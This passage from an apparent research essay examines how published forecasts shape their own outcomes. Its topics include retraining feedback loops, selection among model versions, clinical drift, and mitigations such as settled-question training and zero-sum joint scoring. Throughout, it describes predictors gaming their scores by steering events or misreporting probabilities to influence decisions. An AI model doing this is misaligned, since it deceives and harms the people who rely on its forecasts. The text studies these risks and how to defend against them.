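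Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the best-scoring forecast is normally not self-consistent. If the way the world responds to forecasts is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth responses, the best-scoring forecast has no chance of being self-consistent unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero or one. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes and simple linear responses, the best-scoring forecast was on average a distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities. Changing the scoring rule can make this error arbitrarily small when there are only two outcomes, but not when there are more. Even with two, some self-consistent forecasts would still score better than others.

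### Selection between versions

A developer can bring back this preference without changing how any single version learns. Suppose the newspaper trains ten versions of its bank-run service on slightly different historical data. Eight settle at 10% and two at 98%. No version's weights respond to its own live scores. The newspaper then makes a comparison that retraining left out: it tries all ten on separate groups of banks and keeps the one with the lowest Brier loss. After 100 independent forecasts each, a 98% version would beat any given 10% version more than 99 times in 100.

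The newspaper could also compare versions over time instead of side by side, keeping a change of settings when the live scores improve and undoing it when they get worse. The choice of learning rate, mixture of training data or checkpoint then carries information about the effects of past forecasts into the next run. Bengio and colleagues' ban on choosing checkpoints by live error closes one of these routes. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) mentions economic competition as another form of selection. Even if no developer compares versions, customers may favour a service whose forecasts make the world easier to predict, because they move to the one with the best record.

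Krueger and colleagues tested this kind of selection directly. Besides the two-number problem, they gave learners a repeated choice between two actions. One action raised the immediate reward by half a point and lowered the next reward by a full point. Training counted only the immediate reward, so a learner working as intended should have taken the half point every time, and learners trained without selection almost always did. Learners trained with population-based training, in which strong learners replace weak ones, often gave up the half point to avoid the larger loss later. A forecaster would be doing the same if it made a slightly worse forecast today to make tomorrow's questions easier.

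The researchers varied the size of the group from 10 to 1,000 learners and the number of training steps between selections. Larger groups and shorter intervals led to more failures. A large group is more likely to contain an unusual learner that benefits from its own influence, and frequent selection gives that learner more chances to spread. A company that tests many candidates every week would therefore run a greater risk than one that compares two versions a year.

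Their simulated news recommender had ten types of user and ten types of article. Each group contained 20 learners, with selection for accuracy every ten steps. Over 20 trials, selection raised accuracy faster, but its extra effect on users appeared only in learners that were more than 60% accurate. At lower accuracies, selection changed users less than ordinary training did. A test on a weak predictor could therefore miss a problem that a stronger one would have, and the developer would see accuracy improve before the problem appeared.

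Krueger and colleagues also tried context swapping, which rotates learners between copies of the environment so that none benefits from changes it made earlier. This reduced failures in the simple tests to nearly the level without selection, although in one setting learners still sacrificed the immediate reward up to 20% of the time. Context swapping didn't work in the recommender, and it wouldn't help with the bank runs described above. A forecast of 98% improves its own score as well as later ones, so the 98% versions would still win even if the newspaper moved its versions from country to country every week.

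In 10 of 30 runs with a different learning method, Q-learning, learners mostly gave up the immediate reward even without selection between them. The researchers had to arrange special starting conditions to get this result. They attribute it to the learner's tendency to repeat its actions, which made its current action look responsible for rewards earned by its previous one. Records that mix a forecaster's habits with their results might mislead a retrained version in a similar way. All of these learners were tiny by current standards, so the experiments identify a mechanism but don't show how strongly it would affect a large language model.

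### Learning from a predecessor's influence

If a predictor is trained only on events from before its release, its training data contain no cases in which its own forecasts affected anything. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, observe that such data do not train it to take its own influence into account. But the data do not train it to ignore that influence either, because they contain no cases in which its forecast could have changed the outcome and didn't. How it behaves once people read its answers therefore depends on how it generalises.

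Retraining changes this situation. Hubinger and colleagues note that data influenced by a close predecessor can contain something like self-reference. After a few years, the newspaper's archive would hold thousands of cases in which a nearly identical system published a forecast and depositors reacted. A new version could learn from them that bank runs follow when a system like itself publishes a figure above 50%. It would need this knowledge both to answer honestly when someone asks what would happen if the newspaper printed 60% and to choose a self-fulfilling forecast on purpose.

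The archive alone doesn't give the new version an incentive to do so. Selection between versions could create one. The new version could also have such an incentive if it searches through possible predictions for the one with the best expected score, which *Joint Scoring Rules* says could happen by design or as learned behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues worry that such a model would favour highly predictable worlds, which are seldom good for people. A forecast of a bad outcome might still come true because people act on it. For example, anyone who reads that a share price will fall does better to sell, even if everyone would prefer the price to rise.

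Whether developers record old forecasts also matters. If the company's record contains only its profits, a new version learns to forecast 13. If the record also includes the published forecasts, it pairs forecasts of 10, 13 and 14.8 with profits of 13, 14.8 and 15.88, and a straight line through these points shows how profit responds to a forecast. The new version can then calculate 17.5 immediately instead of approaching it through repeated retraining. But it still can't predict what the company would earn without a forecast, because a forecast was published in all of these cases.

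### Clinical models that learn from treated patients

In hospitals, earlier models have influenced the data used to train later ones, because doctors use risk scores to prevent the events that the scores predict. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh argued in 2019 that the more a model and the treatments it prompts improve outcomes, the faster the model will appear to degrade. They warned that refitting it may not be the best response.

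*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) distinguishes shifts in data that come from outside, such as an ageing population, from shifts that a model's own use causes. Both can make accuracy fall, so a hospital sees the same symptom and refitting looks like the right response to either. Retraining on recent patients corrects for the ageing population, but it also trains the new version to underestimate the risk for patients who did well because doctors treated them in response to the old score.

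*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with influenza. High risk estimates lead to widespread vaccination, so the next year's data show little influenza, and a model fitted to those data makes vaccination seem no longer necessary. The same could happen to the patient whose blood-clot risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. If doctors treat everyone who scores above 25%, successive versions of the model will put this patient's risk at 50%, 10%, 50% and 10%. Each version fits its own data perfectly, but every second version leads doctors to withhold treatment from someone who needs it.

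The swings can die out if doctors respond more gradually. Suppose each point in the score leads to enough treatment to lower the risk by two-thirds of a point. The scores then go from 50% to 17%, 39%, 24% and 34%, and eventually settle at 30%. Liley and colleagues prove that when doctors respond smoothly and treat more as the score rises, there is exactly one stable score, and successive scores alternate above and below it. The swings continue forever if, at the stable score, a one-point rise in the score lowers the risk by a point or more. Liley and colleagues consider both settling and endless swings undesirable, since even a settled score doesn't show the untreated risk. They also show that a better method of fitting the model can make its actual performance worse.

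Scotland's SPARRA score, which predicts emergency hospital admissions, is a real example. Family doctors have had access to its third version for years, and *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* warns that their response may have changed the data used to train the fourth. If some risk factor led to high scores and doctors followed up those patients closely, the factor might look harmless in the new data. Replacing the old score would then remove the warnings that had kept the risk down. The developers suggest showing doctors whichever of the two scores is higher, which slightly reduces accuracy but avoids underestimating anyone's risk for this reason. They don't measure how much the third version distorted the data.

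*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) used records from 130,000 patients to simulate how large the distortion could be. In one simulation, a model predicted deaths after admission to intensive care, and the researchers retrained it at regular intervals. They assumed that acting on the model's warnings prevented 5% of the deaths it correctly predicted, and that staff neglect harmed 1% of the patients it correctly called safe. After one retraining, the model's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, fell from 0.82 to 0.74. Its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged, fell from 0.44 to 0.27. These are large losses for such small effects on patients. Because the simulation included both effects, prevented deaths may not explain the whole decline.

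A model can also affect the data used to train a different model. In another simulation by Vaid and colleagues, doctors used a model that predicted kidney injury, and preventing the injuries also prevented deaths. When half of the model's correct warnings prevented an injury, 185 of 1,074 deaths no longer appeared in the records used to train a separate mortality model, and that model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems track which patients the predictions affected. Tracking would help, but in the simulations neither marking those patients nor removing them from the data fully restored performance.

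Influence can also make a pessimistic forecast come true. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a treatment in which a machine takes over the work of the lungs. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so they are denied ECMO and die. Retraining then lowers the prediction to 0%. If ECMO improves enough to save such patients, the records will never show it, because none of them gets the treatment. Drift is enough to make the fatal mistake permanent, even though no model in this example gains anything from a death.

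### Frequency, delay and audience size

The more often a developer retrains, the faster the forecasts drift. With annual retraining, the company's forecast reaches 15.88 after three years. With monthly retraining, it would be within 0.02 of 17.5 after one year if profits respond within the month. Frequent updates also give a developer who selects between versions more opportunities to reward influence.

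These figures assume that each version learns only from the latest profits, but Bengio and colleagues' design keeps all the old records in each new dataset. If the developer gives every past profit equal weight, including the original 10, the first three retrained forecasts are 11.5, 12.3 and about 12.8, and the tenth is still only 14.3. The old records slow the drift considerably, though the forecasts still head towards 17.5. They also slow the model's response to genuine changes in the company's business. If half of the data in every run were clean records, from times when nobody saw a forecast, the forecasts would settle at about 12.1 instead of 17.5.

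Some predictors lose little accuracy when they are retrained less often. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) compared retraining schedules for a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit. From 2018 to 2023, the model's average AUROC was 0.875 without retraining, 0.893 with retraining every six months and 0.892 with retraining every three months. Retraining every three months instead of six would have doubled the number of passes through the feedback loop without improving the average AUROC. SPARRA's developers trained a model on data up to May 2014 and found no significant loss of accuracy by May 2017, as long as they recalculated patients' scores from current records.

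A longer delay between a forecast and its outcome slows the feedback loop, but each cycle can then move the forecast further. A developer can't retrain on an outcome that hasn't happened, so a service that forecasts a year ahead can complete the loop at most once a year. But a longer delay also gives people more time to act on the forecast. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that loops are a particular concern when the gap between prediction and outcome is considerable. If the newspaper forecasts a bank run within the next hour, few readers can respond in time, so the forecast will barely affect the records. A three-month forecast leaves time for depositors to leave, journalists to investigate and the central bank to step in.

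Audience size affects both where the forecasts end up and how fast they get there. The table shows how the company's forecast changes if the effect on its profit is proportional to the number of readers. The first forecast is 10 in every case, and each version learns only from the latest profit.

| Readers, compared with the original example | Change in profit when the forecast rises by 1 | First retrained forecast | Third retrained forecast | Final forecast |
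|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.06 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| Half | 0.3 | 11.5 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| The same | 0.6 | 13 | 15.9 | 17.5 |
| Twice as many | 1.2 | 16 | 31.8 | Keeps rising |

With a tenth of the readers, retraining on published outcomes is almost harmless. With twice the readers, a change in the forecast changes the profit by a larger amount, so the forecasts don't settle and each version forecasts a higher profit than the last. No real company's profit could rise for ever, but the forecasts could rise a long way before something stopped them. A service could cross this threshold just by becoming more popular, with no change to its model or training procedure.

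The number of readers is only a rough guide, because some have much more influence than others. A bank-run forecast might go only to the central bank, but if the central bank lends to every bank with a high risk score, the next version will learn that those banks were safe.

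## Ways to keep answers current without training on their effects

A developer can avoid these feedback loops by never training on outcomes that its own published answers may have affected. According to the fourth premise of the argument against frozen predictors, training on those outcomes is the best way to keep a predictor up to date, so avoiding them would make it less accurate. Whether the premise is true depends on how good the alternatives are. Besides withholding some answers, the newspaper could give new information to a model with fixed weights, train on questions that were settled before the model answered them, continue training on new text, or learn from other people's forecasts. It could also train on affected outcomes but score its predictors so that they gain nothing by influencing those outcomes.

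### Fixed weights with current inputs

Weather forecasting shows how well a model with fixed weights can work when it gets current data as input. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run a machine-learned model called AIFS alongside its physics-based one since February 2025. ECMWF trained AIFS on decades of reconstructed past weather, and the weights stay fixed between upgrades. The model takes in the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, and repeats this step on its own output to forecast further ahead. At launch, ECMWF reported gains of up to 20% over physics-based models on some measures. But a storm doesn't change course because someone forecast it, so a weather service could train on the outcomes of its published forecasts without rewarding influence. Bank runs are a harder case, because people react to the forecast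 and the patterns change more.

For human affairs, the best evidence comes from the forecasting platform Metaculus, which runs tournaments for AI forecasting systems, or bots. It compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters, and a score of zero means the teams did equally well. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. In the summer they scored −0.26, as Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). The summer gap is far too small to show that the professionals were better (p = 0.935), although four of them beat every individual bot.

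Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. An AI from the company Preseen came third in the spring, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) shows that on 20 August a bot led the summer contest and two more were in the top five. In October, AFP reported that AI systems had taken the top two places.

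Most of the leading bots whose makers have described them combine existing language models with a lot of searching. The winner of the spring bot tournament, GreeneiBot2, ran several searches in parallel, passed the results to commercial models and combined the answers from several runs. The best open-source bot, in 11th place, took the median forecast of several companies' models. Mantic, whose bot came fourth, writes in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* that the most successful approach so far has been to combine an off-the-shelf model with specialised research. Mantic's own 2025 tournament results came from models it had not trained further.

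None of these descriptions mentions training a bot on the outcomes of its own published forecasts. Some makers keep their methods private, so a leading bot may have been trained this way, but other bots came close to professional level apparently without it.

The tournaments also suggest that somewhat older weights are not a great handicap when a bot has current news. Metaculus gave 65 of its own bots the same instructions. The bot using OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, averaged 8.46 points, almost the same as the 8.62 for GPT-5.2, released eight months later. GPT-5.1 scored 11.32, but the margins of error overlap. In Metaculus' survey of bot makers, the release date of a bot's main model correlated only weakly with the bot's score (0.14, among 35 bots), which could easily be chance. Models differ in much more than age, so neither comparison isolates the effect of old weights.

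Having some recent news matters more than how a bot finds it. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, retrieved articles raised accuracy by 9–18% across models, even though all the articles were published at least a month before the event. Eleven of Metaculus' bots used the same model with different search tools and scored about the same.

Current inputs can't fix concept drift unless they reveal what has changed and the model uses that information properly. Search can also return the service's own forecasts to it as inputs. Suppose that on Monday the newspaper prints a 30% chance of a run, and five other outlets repeat the figure. On Tuesday, the service finds the five articles, treats them as independent evidence and raises its forecast to 40%. The weights haven't changed and no score rewards the model for the increase, but readers get a worse forecast. The newspaper could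 reduce the problem by labelling or removing articles that quote its forecasts, though it would miss those that repeat the figure without saying where it came from.

### Practising on settled questions

Developers can use past events to improve a model's judgement as well as to test it. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, collected 10,000 settled yes/no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each question, they picked a random date when it was still open, gathered news headlines from before that date and asked a model for a probability. The reward was minus the squared error of the forecast.

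Suppose a model makes four attempts at a question about a bank that failed last year, and answers 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The rewards are −0.64, −0.36, −0.16 and −0.04, with an average of −0.30. Training makes the 60% and 80% answers more likely, because their rewards are above average, and the other two less likely. The program scores all four against an outcome that was fixed before the model saw the question. The model's answers can't affect that outcome, so it can raise its reward only by predicting better. For the same reason, a developer can safely use these scores to choose between versions of the model, as long as the questions leave out events that earlier versions influenced.

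On 1,265 later questions, the untrained model had a Brier score of 0.215 (lower is better). After training on the 10,000 questions and another 100,000 that software had generated, it scored 0.190 when the researchers combined seven of its answers to each question. OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202. The trained model was still much less accurate than Polymarket's prices, which scored 0.151.

Mantic later trained a larger open model, gpt-oss-120b, on about 10,000 settled questions. It scored forecasts on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In this experiment, Mantic's research and forecasting tools improved the score more than training on outcomes did. Without the tools, training added only about 3 points, and the trained model never matched an untrained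 one that had them.

In these two projects, researchers gathered the evidence before training began. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) instead let the model search during training, so the reward also shaped how it searched. Its average number of searches per attempt fell from 3.8 to 2.25. On 265 test questions, it scored 0.254 against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the cost. The saving is large, but the difference in accuracy is tiny, and on the usual Brier scale, where lower is better, a constant forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, slightly better than either model.

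Developers can produce settled questions in large numbers. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,183 questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. Training on them enabled an 8-billion-parameter model to outscore a 120-billion-parameter one on the paper's version of the Brier score. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes a new set of questions made in much the same way from newer articles, with outcomes between August 2025 and February 2026. The newspaper could likewise refresh its training questions every few months without using any forecast its readers had seen.

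Training on settled questions is also faster than waiting for new outcomes. *OpenForecaster*, the researchers' own summary of their work, explains that predicting future events would have been too slow because they would have had to wait at least weeks for a useful signal. They chose settled questions for convenience, not safety. A service that publishes 50 forecasts a day would need almost three years to collect as many outcomes as their 52,183 questions provided. The researchers also compared training on the questions in date order with training in random order, and found no notable difference. This is evidence against the idea that the latest outcomes are especially valuable, but it is weak because the questions covered only about 16 months.

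Training on settled questions can't teach a model about changes that have not yet affected any outcome in the set. If the newspaper's earlier forecasts affected some of the events, the training data also includes the effects of those forecasts, unless the developer removes the questions about those events.

### Leaked answers

Training a forecaster on past questions works only if it can't find out what happened, and the question itself can leak the answer. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, more than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer word for word, even though the model that wrote them had been instructed to avoid this. Training improved the forecaster once the leaks were removed, but training with the leaks left in made it worse, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question instead of weighing evidence.

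Search engines are another source of leaks, because old pages change. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google's option to show only pages from before a given date. For 71% of 393 questions, at least one page contained major information from after that date, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. Some pages had been updated, and others displayed links to newer stories. A model's Brier score was 0.24 with documents without leaks and 0.10 with documents that stated or strongly suggested the answer. That difference is several times larger than the improvement Turtel and colleagues found from training.

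The choice of questions can also reveal something about outcomes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a company that shut down in 2024. Journalists wrote little about it afterwards, so software that generates questions from news articles will rarely produce one about its results in 2025. A model could learn that companies in its practice questions usually survive. A service that predicts bank runs, if trained this way, might underestimate the risk to banks that are about to fail.

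Turtel and colleagues used only test questions with forecast dates after the last training question was settled, and they had another model flag news that should not yet have been available. They also showed the model each training question only once, because repeated passes taught it the outcomes. Mantic's experiment was less strict, since its training questions ran to December 2025 but its test questions came from the second quarter of that year. The background for a training question about the autumn could have mentioned how spring events turned out, so some of the 7-point gain may reflect leaked information.

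These problems make offline training look better than it is, which could bias a comparison with live training. Developers can avoid this by testing the finished model on events that haven't happened yet. They can do so without training on the results, as long as they don't use them to choose the next version either.

### Continued training on new text

Settled questions mostly train a model's judgement. To teach it new facts, a developer can resume its original training task, predicting the next word, on articles and web pages written since the last update. Li, Armandpour and colleagues tested this in *TiC-LM* on 114 monthly snapshots of the web. Models updated this way, with some older text mixed in, predicted general web text about as well as models retrained from scratch, and took 2.6 times less computation to train. Frequent updates are therefore more practical than they may seem, although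 newer weights don't always improve forecasts, as the stock-return experiment by Chen and colleagues showed.

Once a model has been trained on the news for March, it may be able to recall the answers to settled questions about March, which are then useless as practice in prediction. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in testing, where a model old enough to have been trained on none of the answers is too outdated to stand in for the current one. In training, the developer can avoid this problem by training the model on each month's questions before that month's text.

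The training text also has gaps. Many news organisations, including Reuters and the Associated Press, have stopped allowing even the non-profit archive Common Crawl to copy their articles, according to *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*. Journalists also report some events late. If depositors have started to use a new payment app but no one has written about it, continued training won't teach the model that a bank run could now happen faster.

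New text can easily contain the effects of earlier answers. Suppose that in March the newspaper printed a 90% chance of a run on the bank, and the bank collapsed. By April, hundreds of articles will describe the collapse. Training a new version to predict the next word in that text doesn't score the March forecast against what happened, so it doesn't directly reward the forecast for coming true. But the new version will learn that banks in that condition fail, even if this one failed only because of the forecast. It may also learn to repeat the old forecasts, since they are part of the text.

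Removing articles that mention the forecast would not be enough, because most articles about the collapse won't mention it. The newspaper would have to remove everything about the banks it had covered, which are also the banks its readers ask about. Other text will dilute a small newspaper's influence, but an AI service with hundreds of millions of users could leave traces of its answers everywhere, and these could be almost impossible to separate out. The Scientist AI proposal calls for recording who said what and when, which would at least let a new version take the old forecasts into account.

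### Learning from other people's forecasts

A prediction market updates its prices all day, long before the outcome is known. A developer can give the current price to a predictor as an input, or train the predictor to match it, with a penalty of (p − m)² for a forecast of p when the price is m. Training on the price provides a signal within hours, even for events a year away.

Market prices are good for a predictor to learn from because they are hard to beat. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that leading models had probably matched elite human forecasters on its benchmark. But many of the benchmark's questions come with a market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark had done worse than if they had copied the price they were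 given, and that none had reliably done better. In Metaculus' survey, bots that checked markets or similar questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.34), but this was not statistically significant after Metaculus corrected for the number of features it tested.

A predictor that imitates the market also copies its mistakes. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes a US Federal Reserve case in which the company's human forecasters barely reacted to prominent news and were right. It argues that an AI anchored to market prices can't do this, because its forecasts move when the market moves. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is sound for a predictor that follows prices closely. Many questions also have no market. Nobody trades on whether a particular action by an AI agent will do harm, so a guardrail that predicts such harm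 would have little market data to learn from.

When traders read the predictor's answers, those answers influence the price it is trained on. Suppose traders give 60% of the weight to the newspaper's published forecast and 40% to their own research, and the newspaper trains its service to match the price. If the forecast is 10% but the traders' research points to 30%, the price is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 18%. The next version forecasts 18%, and the one after that 22.8%. The feedback slows learning in this case, but later versions still approach 30%. If traders relied entirely on the newspaper's forecast, the service would learn nothing from them.

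The result is worse when traders also expect the forecast to affect the outcome. Investors in the fictional company whose profit rises with its published forecast would include that effect in their estimates. A service that learned from those estimates would drift from 10 to 17.5, as it would if trained on the profits, but it would get there sooner because the newspaper wouldn't have to wait for the company's accounts.

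The newspaper could avoid both problems by paying a panel of forecasters who never see its service's answers. Metaculus similarly hides professionals' forecasts from bots so that the bots can't copy them. But a panel is expensive, and its members may still notice how the published forecast has affected share prices or deposits.

### Scoring predictors against each other

The methods described so far are meant to keep the effects of published answers out of training. Rubi Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* proposes a way to train predictors on outcomes their answers have affected without rewarding them for that influence.

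The method starts with a forecast for each action that someone might take. Suppose a central bank wants to save a struggling bank and has to decide whether to lend to it. The struggling bank has a 50% chance of survival with a loan and a 25% chance without one. The central bank asks a single predictor about both options and picks the one with the higher forecast. The predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened, so a score closer to zero is better.

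If the predictor is honest, the central bank lends, and the average score is −0.69. If the predictor claims that a loan would give the bank only a 20% chance of surviving, the central bank doesn't lend, and the bank becomes more likely to fail. The predictor's average score improves to −0.56 because the outcome is now less uncertain. The false claim is never checked because the central bank didn't make the loan.

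Hudson's solution is to ask two predictors and score each one by how much it beats the other:

S₁ = s(p₁, o) − s(p₂, o).

Here s is the ordinary score, p₁ and p₂ are the two forecasts for the option taken, and o is the outcome. With more than two predictors, each one's score is its ordinary score minus the average of the others' ordinary scores. The scores always add up to zero. An outcome that is easier to predict raises every predictor's ordinary score equally, so none of them gains from steering towards it.

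Suppose the first predictor again claims that a loan would give the bank only a 20% chance, while the second honestly says 50%. The central bank uses the most favourable forecast for each option, so it lends. The ordinary scores average −0.92 and −0.69, so the first predictor receives −0.22 and the second +0.22. Exaggerating the bank's prospects without a loan would also fail, because the central bank would then decide not to lend and the exaggeration would score worse than an honest forecast.

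Hudson proves that if all the predictors know the true probabilities and none can improve its score by changing only its own forecasts, this competition always leads to the best option and to honest forecasts for it. Hudson also proves that any scoring rule that treats all actions and outcomes alike must be zero-sum to achieve this, so the incentive for honesty is unlikely to arise by accident.

In the experiment, models forecast the probabilities of eight outcomes for each of eight actions, and a simulated decision-maker used the forecasts to choose one. Hudson deliberately let training take account of how the forecasts affected the choice. With ordinary scoring, the models became very accurate about the action the decision-maker took, but their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring,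 both measures of accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept rising.

In a second experiment, zero-sum scoring reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it. When the two competing forecasts differed slightly, manipulation fell faster and further than when the incentive to manipulate was simply removed, an approach Hudson compares to training on historical data.

The newspaper could treat each figure it might print as an action. Two predictors would estimate the probability of a run if it printed 10%, 60% or 90%, and the editors would choose the accurate figure they thought would do least harm. The predictors could then train on what happened that week, so they would pick up many kinds of drift quickly. But they would learn only about the figures the newspaper printed. If it always printed 10%, the estimates for 60% and 90% could go badly out of date without anyone noticing.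 Hudson shows that occasionally choosing at random between acceptable options rewards honest forecasts for all of them.

The list of actions also has to cover the ways a forecast can affect events. Hudson gives the example of a professor who asks which restaurant to visit but not what to order. A predictor could still influence the order, for instance by forecasting that the professor won't enjoy an expensive dish. Similarly, the wording of a newspaper report might alarm depositors even when the figure doesn't.

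The proofs don't cover predictors with different information. If one predictor knew much more than its rival about what happens without a loan, it might gain by steering the central bank towards that option, because it could beat its rival by a wider margin there. Developers could limit this by using two versions of the same model, as the experiment did, but nobody has tested the method on real forecasts.

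Zero-sum scores also can't show whether the predictors are improving, because their average is always zero, so a developer who wants to know will look at ordinary accuracy. If the developer then keeps the pair with the best live record, the predictors are again rewarded for making events easier to predict.

### What live outcomes might add

The table compares the five methods.

| Method | Evidence that it works | Drift it can't fix | How influence still gets in |
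|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights with current inputs | Bots came close to professional forecasters in 2026 | Changes that the inputs don't reveal | Articles that repeat earlier forecasts |
| Settled questions | Brier score improved from 0.215 to 0.190 (Turtel and colleagues) | Changes too recent to appear in outcomes | Past events that earlier versions affected |
| New text | Matched retraining from scratch with 2.6 times less computation | Changes nobody has written about | Reports of what earlier answers caused |
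| Other people's forecasts | Polymarket prices scored 0.151, better than any model tested by Turtel and colleagues | Changes that forecasters miss, and questions nobody else forecasts | Forecasters who read the predictor's answers |
| Zero-sum joint scoring | Prevented manipulation in a small simulation | Changes in what untried actions would do | Effects that the listed actions don't cover |

A developer can combine these methods, so the fourth premise requires that training on the outcomes of published answers adds accuracy beyond what the methods achieve together. A fair test would give two copies of the same model the same current news. One copy would train on settled questions, new text and unread answers. The other would train on the same mixture, but with some examples replaced by the outcomes of its own published answers. The developer would then test both copies on new questions,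 publishing a random selection of their forecasts and withholding the rest.

The withheld forecasts are essential for working out what the copy trained on published outcomes has learned. If it did better on those forecasts too, it would have learned something useful about the world. If it did better only when people read its forecasts, it might have learned to predict their reactions or to influence them. The developer could look for influence by checking whether bank runs became more or less common when a forecast was published.

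The test would also have to be large. If the difference between the two copies' squared errors had a standard deviation of about 0.1 across questions, the developer would need roughly 3,100 questions for an 80% chance of detecting an average improvement of 0.005. Metaculus compared bots with professionals on only 99 questions in spring 2026.

Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. The closest experiment is *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trained three small models on live outcomes for eight days. Each evening, the models forecast the answers to up to 500 questions about the next day, such as what the highest temperature in Dallas would be. The system stored the forecasts, collected the outcomes 24 hours later and updated the weights. On average, about 36% of the questions had no available answer by then, so the system discarded them.

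All three models generally became more accurate over the eight days, and some of them beat GPT-5.4 with web search on some days. But Han and colleagues didn't train a matching set of models on settled questions, so the improvement may have come from practice in general rather than from fresh outcomes. The models could also look up betting odds, so they may have learned partly to copy the market. Even if fresh outcomes helped, the forecasts used in training only had to be stored, not published. A newspaper could run the same daily process on thousands of questions without printing the answers.

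In the survey of bot makers, some had entered their bots in MiniBench, a Metaculus contest that runs every two weeks, and used the live results to improve the design. Doing so had no clear relationship with performance in the main tournament (a correlation of −0.07, among 37 bots). Testing on past questions had a correlation of 0.11 with performance, which could also be chance. The sample is small, and these makers were adjusting software rather than training weights.

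Training on the outcomes of published forecasts would probably help most where readers' reactions largely decide what happens, as in a bank run. A predictor can't learn how people respond to its own forecasts from settled questions or from answers nobody reads. But in these cases, a predictor trained on people's reactions would also have the most to gain from influencing them.

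## Whether competition pushes developers to train on live outcomes

Developers might train on the outcomes of published answers even if doing so adds little accuracy, because the data are cheap or because a rival does it. The argument against frozen predictors depends on the assumptions that buyers pay for current answers and that developers who refuse to train on live outcomes lose to those who train on them. Developers of advertising platforms, coding tools, chatbots, medical software and credit scores have all had to choose whether to train on live outcomes.

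### Why restricted systems might lose

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen makes the general argument that agent AIs will beat tool AIs both commercially and in intelligence. A tool AI only computes answers and leaves people to act on them, while an agent AI acts for itself.

The commercial argument for agents starts with the time that human review takes. If review takes half the time a trading system needs for each decision, faster software can at most double the system's speed. A competitor that drops the reviewer doesn't have this limit. Customers also want results more than advice, as a driver wants to arrive and not just know the route. Regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but Gwern expects that "the pressure will always be there". *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*,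 also says that AI companies are building agents because users want them and it makes business sense.

The argument about intelligence is that a system learns faster if it can choose its own data, experiments and tools. An agent can also do whatever a tool AI does by answering and taking no other action, so it should never do worse than one if it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

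Neither argument shows that developers must train on the outcomes of published answers. A trading firm can dismiss its human reviewers and let software trade on forecasts from a model whose weights never change. Choosing good experiments doesn't require live scores either. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio describes using a predictor to estimate how much each possible experiment would reduce its uncertainty. A separate system could then choose an experiment that is informative and safe.

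One of Gwern's examples comes closer to the premise. YouTube replaced a system that predicted which video a viewer would watch next with one that used reinforcement learning to train on the rewards its own recommendations earned.

### What buyers might want instead

Bengio accepts much of the commercial argument and told 80,000 Hours that the world is demanding agents with goals. He expects to offer such agents eventually, built on the Scientist AI Predictor, but LawZero will start with a guardrail for other companies' agents. He thinks AI companies take excessive risks because they know of no method that would keep them competitive and also give strong assurances of safety, and that using such a method, if one existed, would benefit them commercially.

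The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, replied that this depends on the cost. Bengio expects training a Scientist AI to cost about as much as training an ordinary model of the same size. A company that wanted a monitor as capable as its agent would need roughly twice the computing power, but he thinks a guardrail could be smaller because it specialises in predicting harm.

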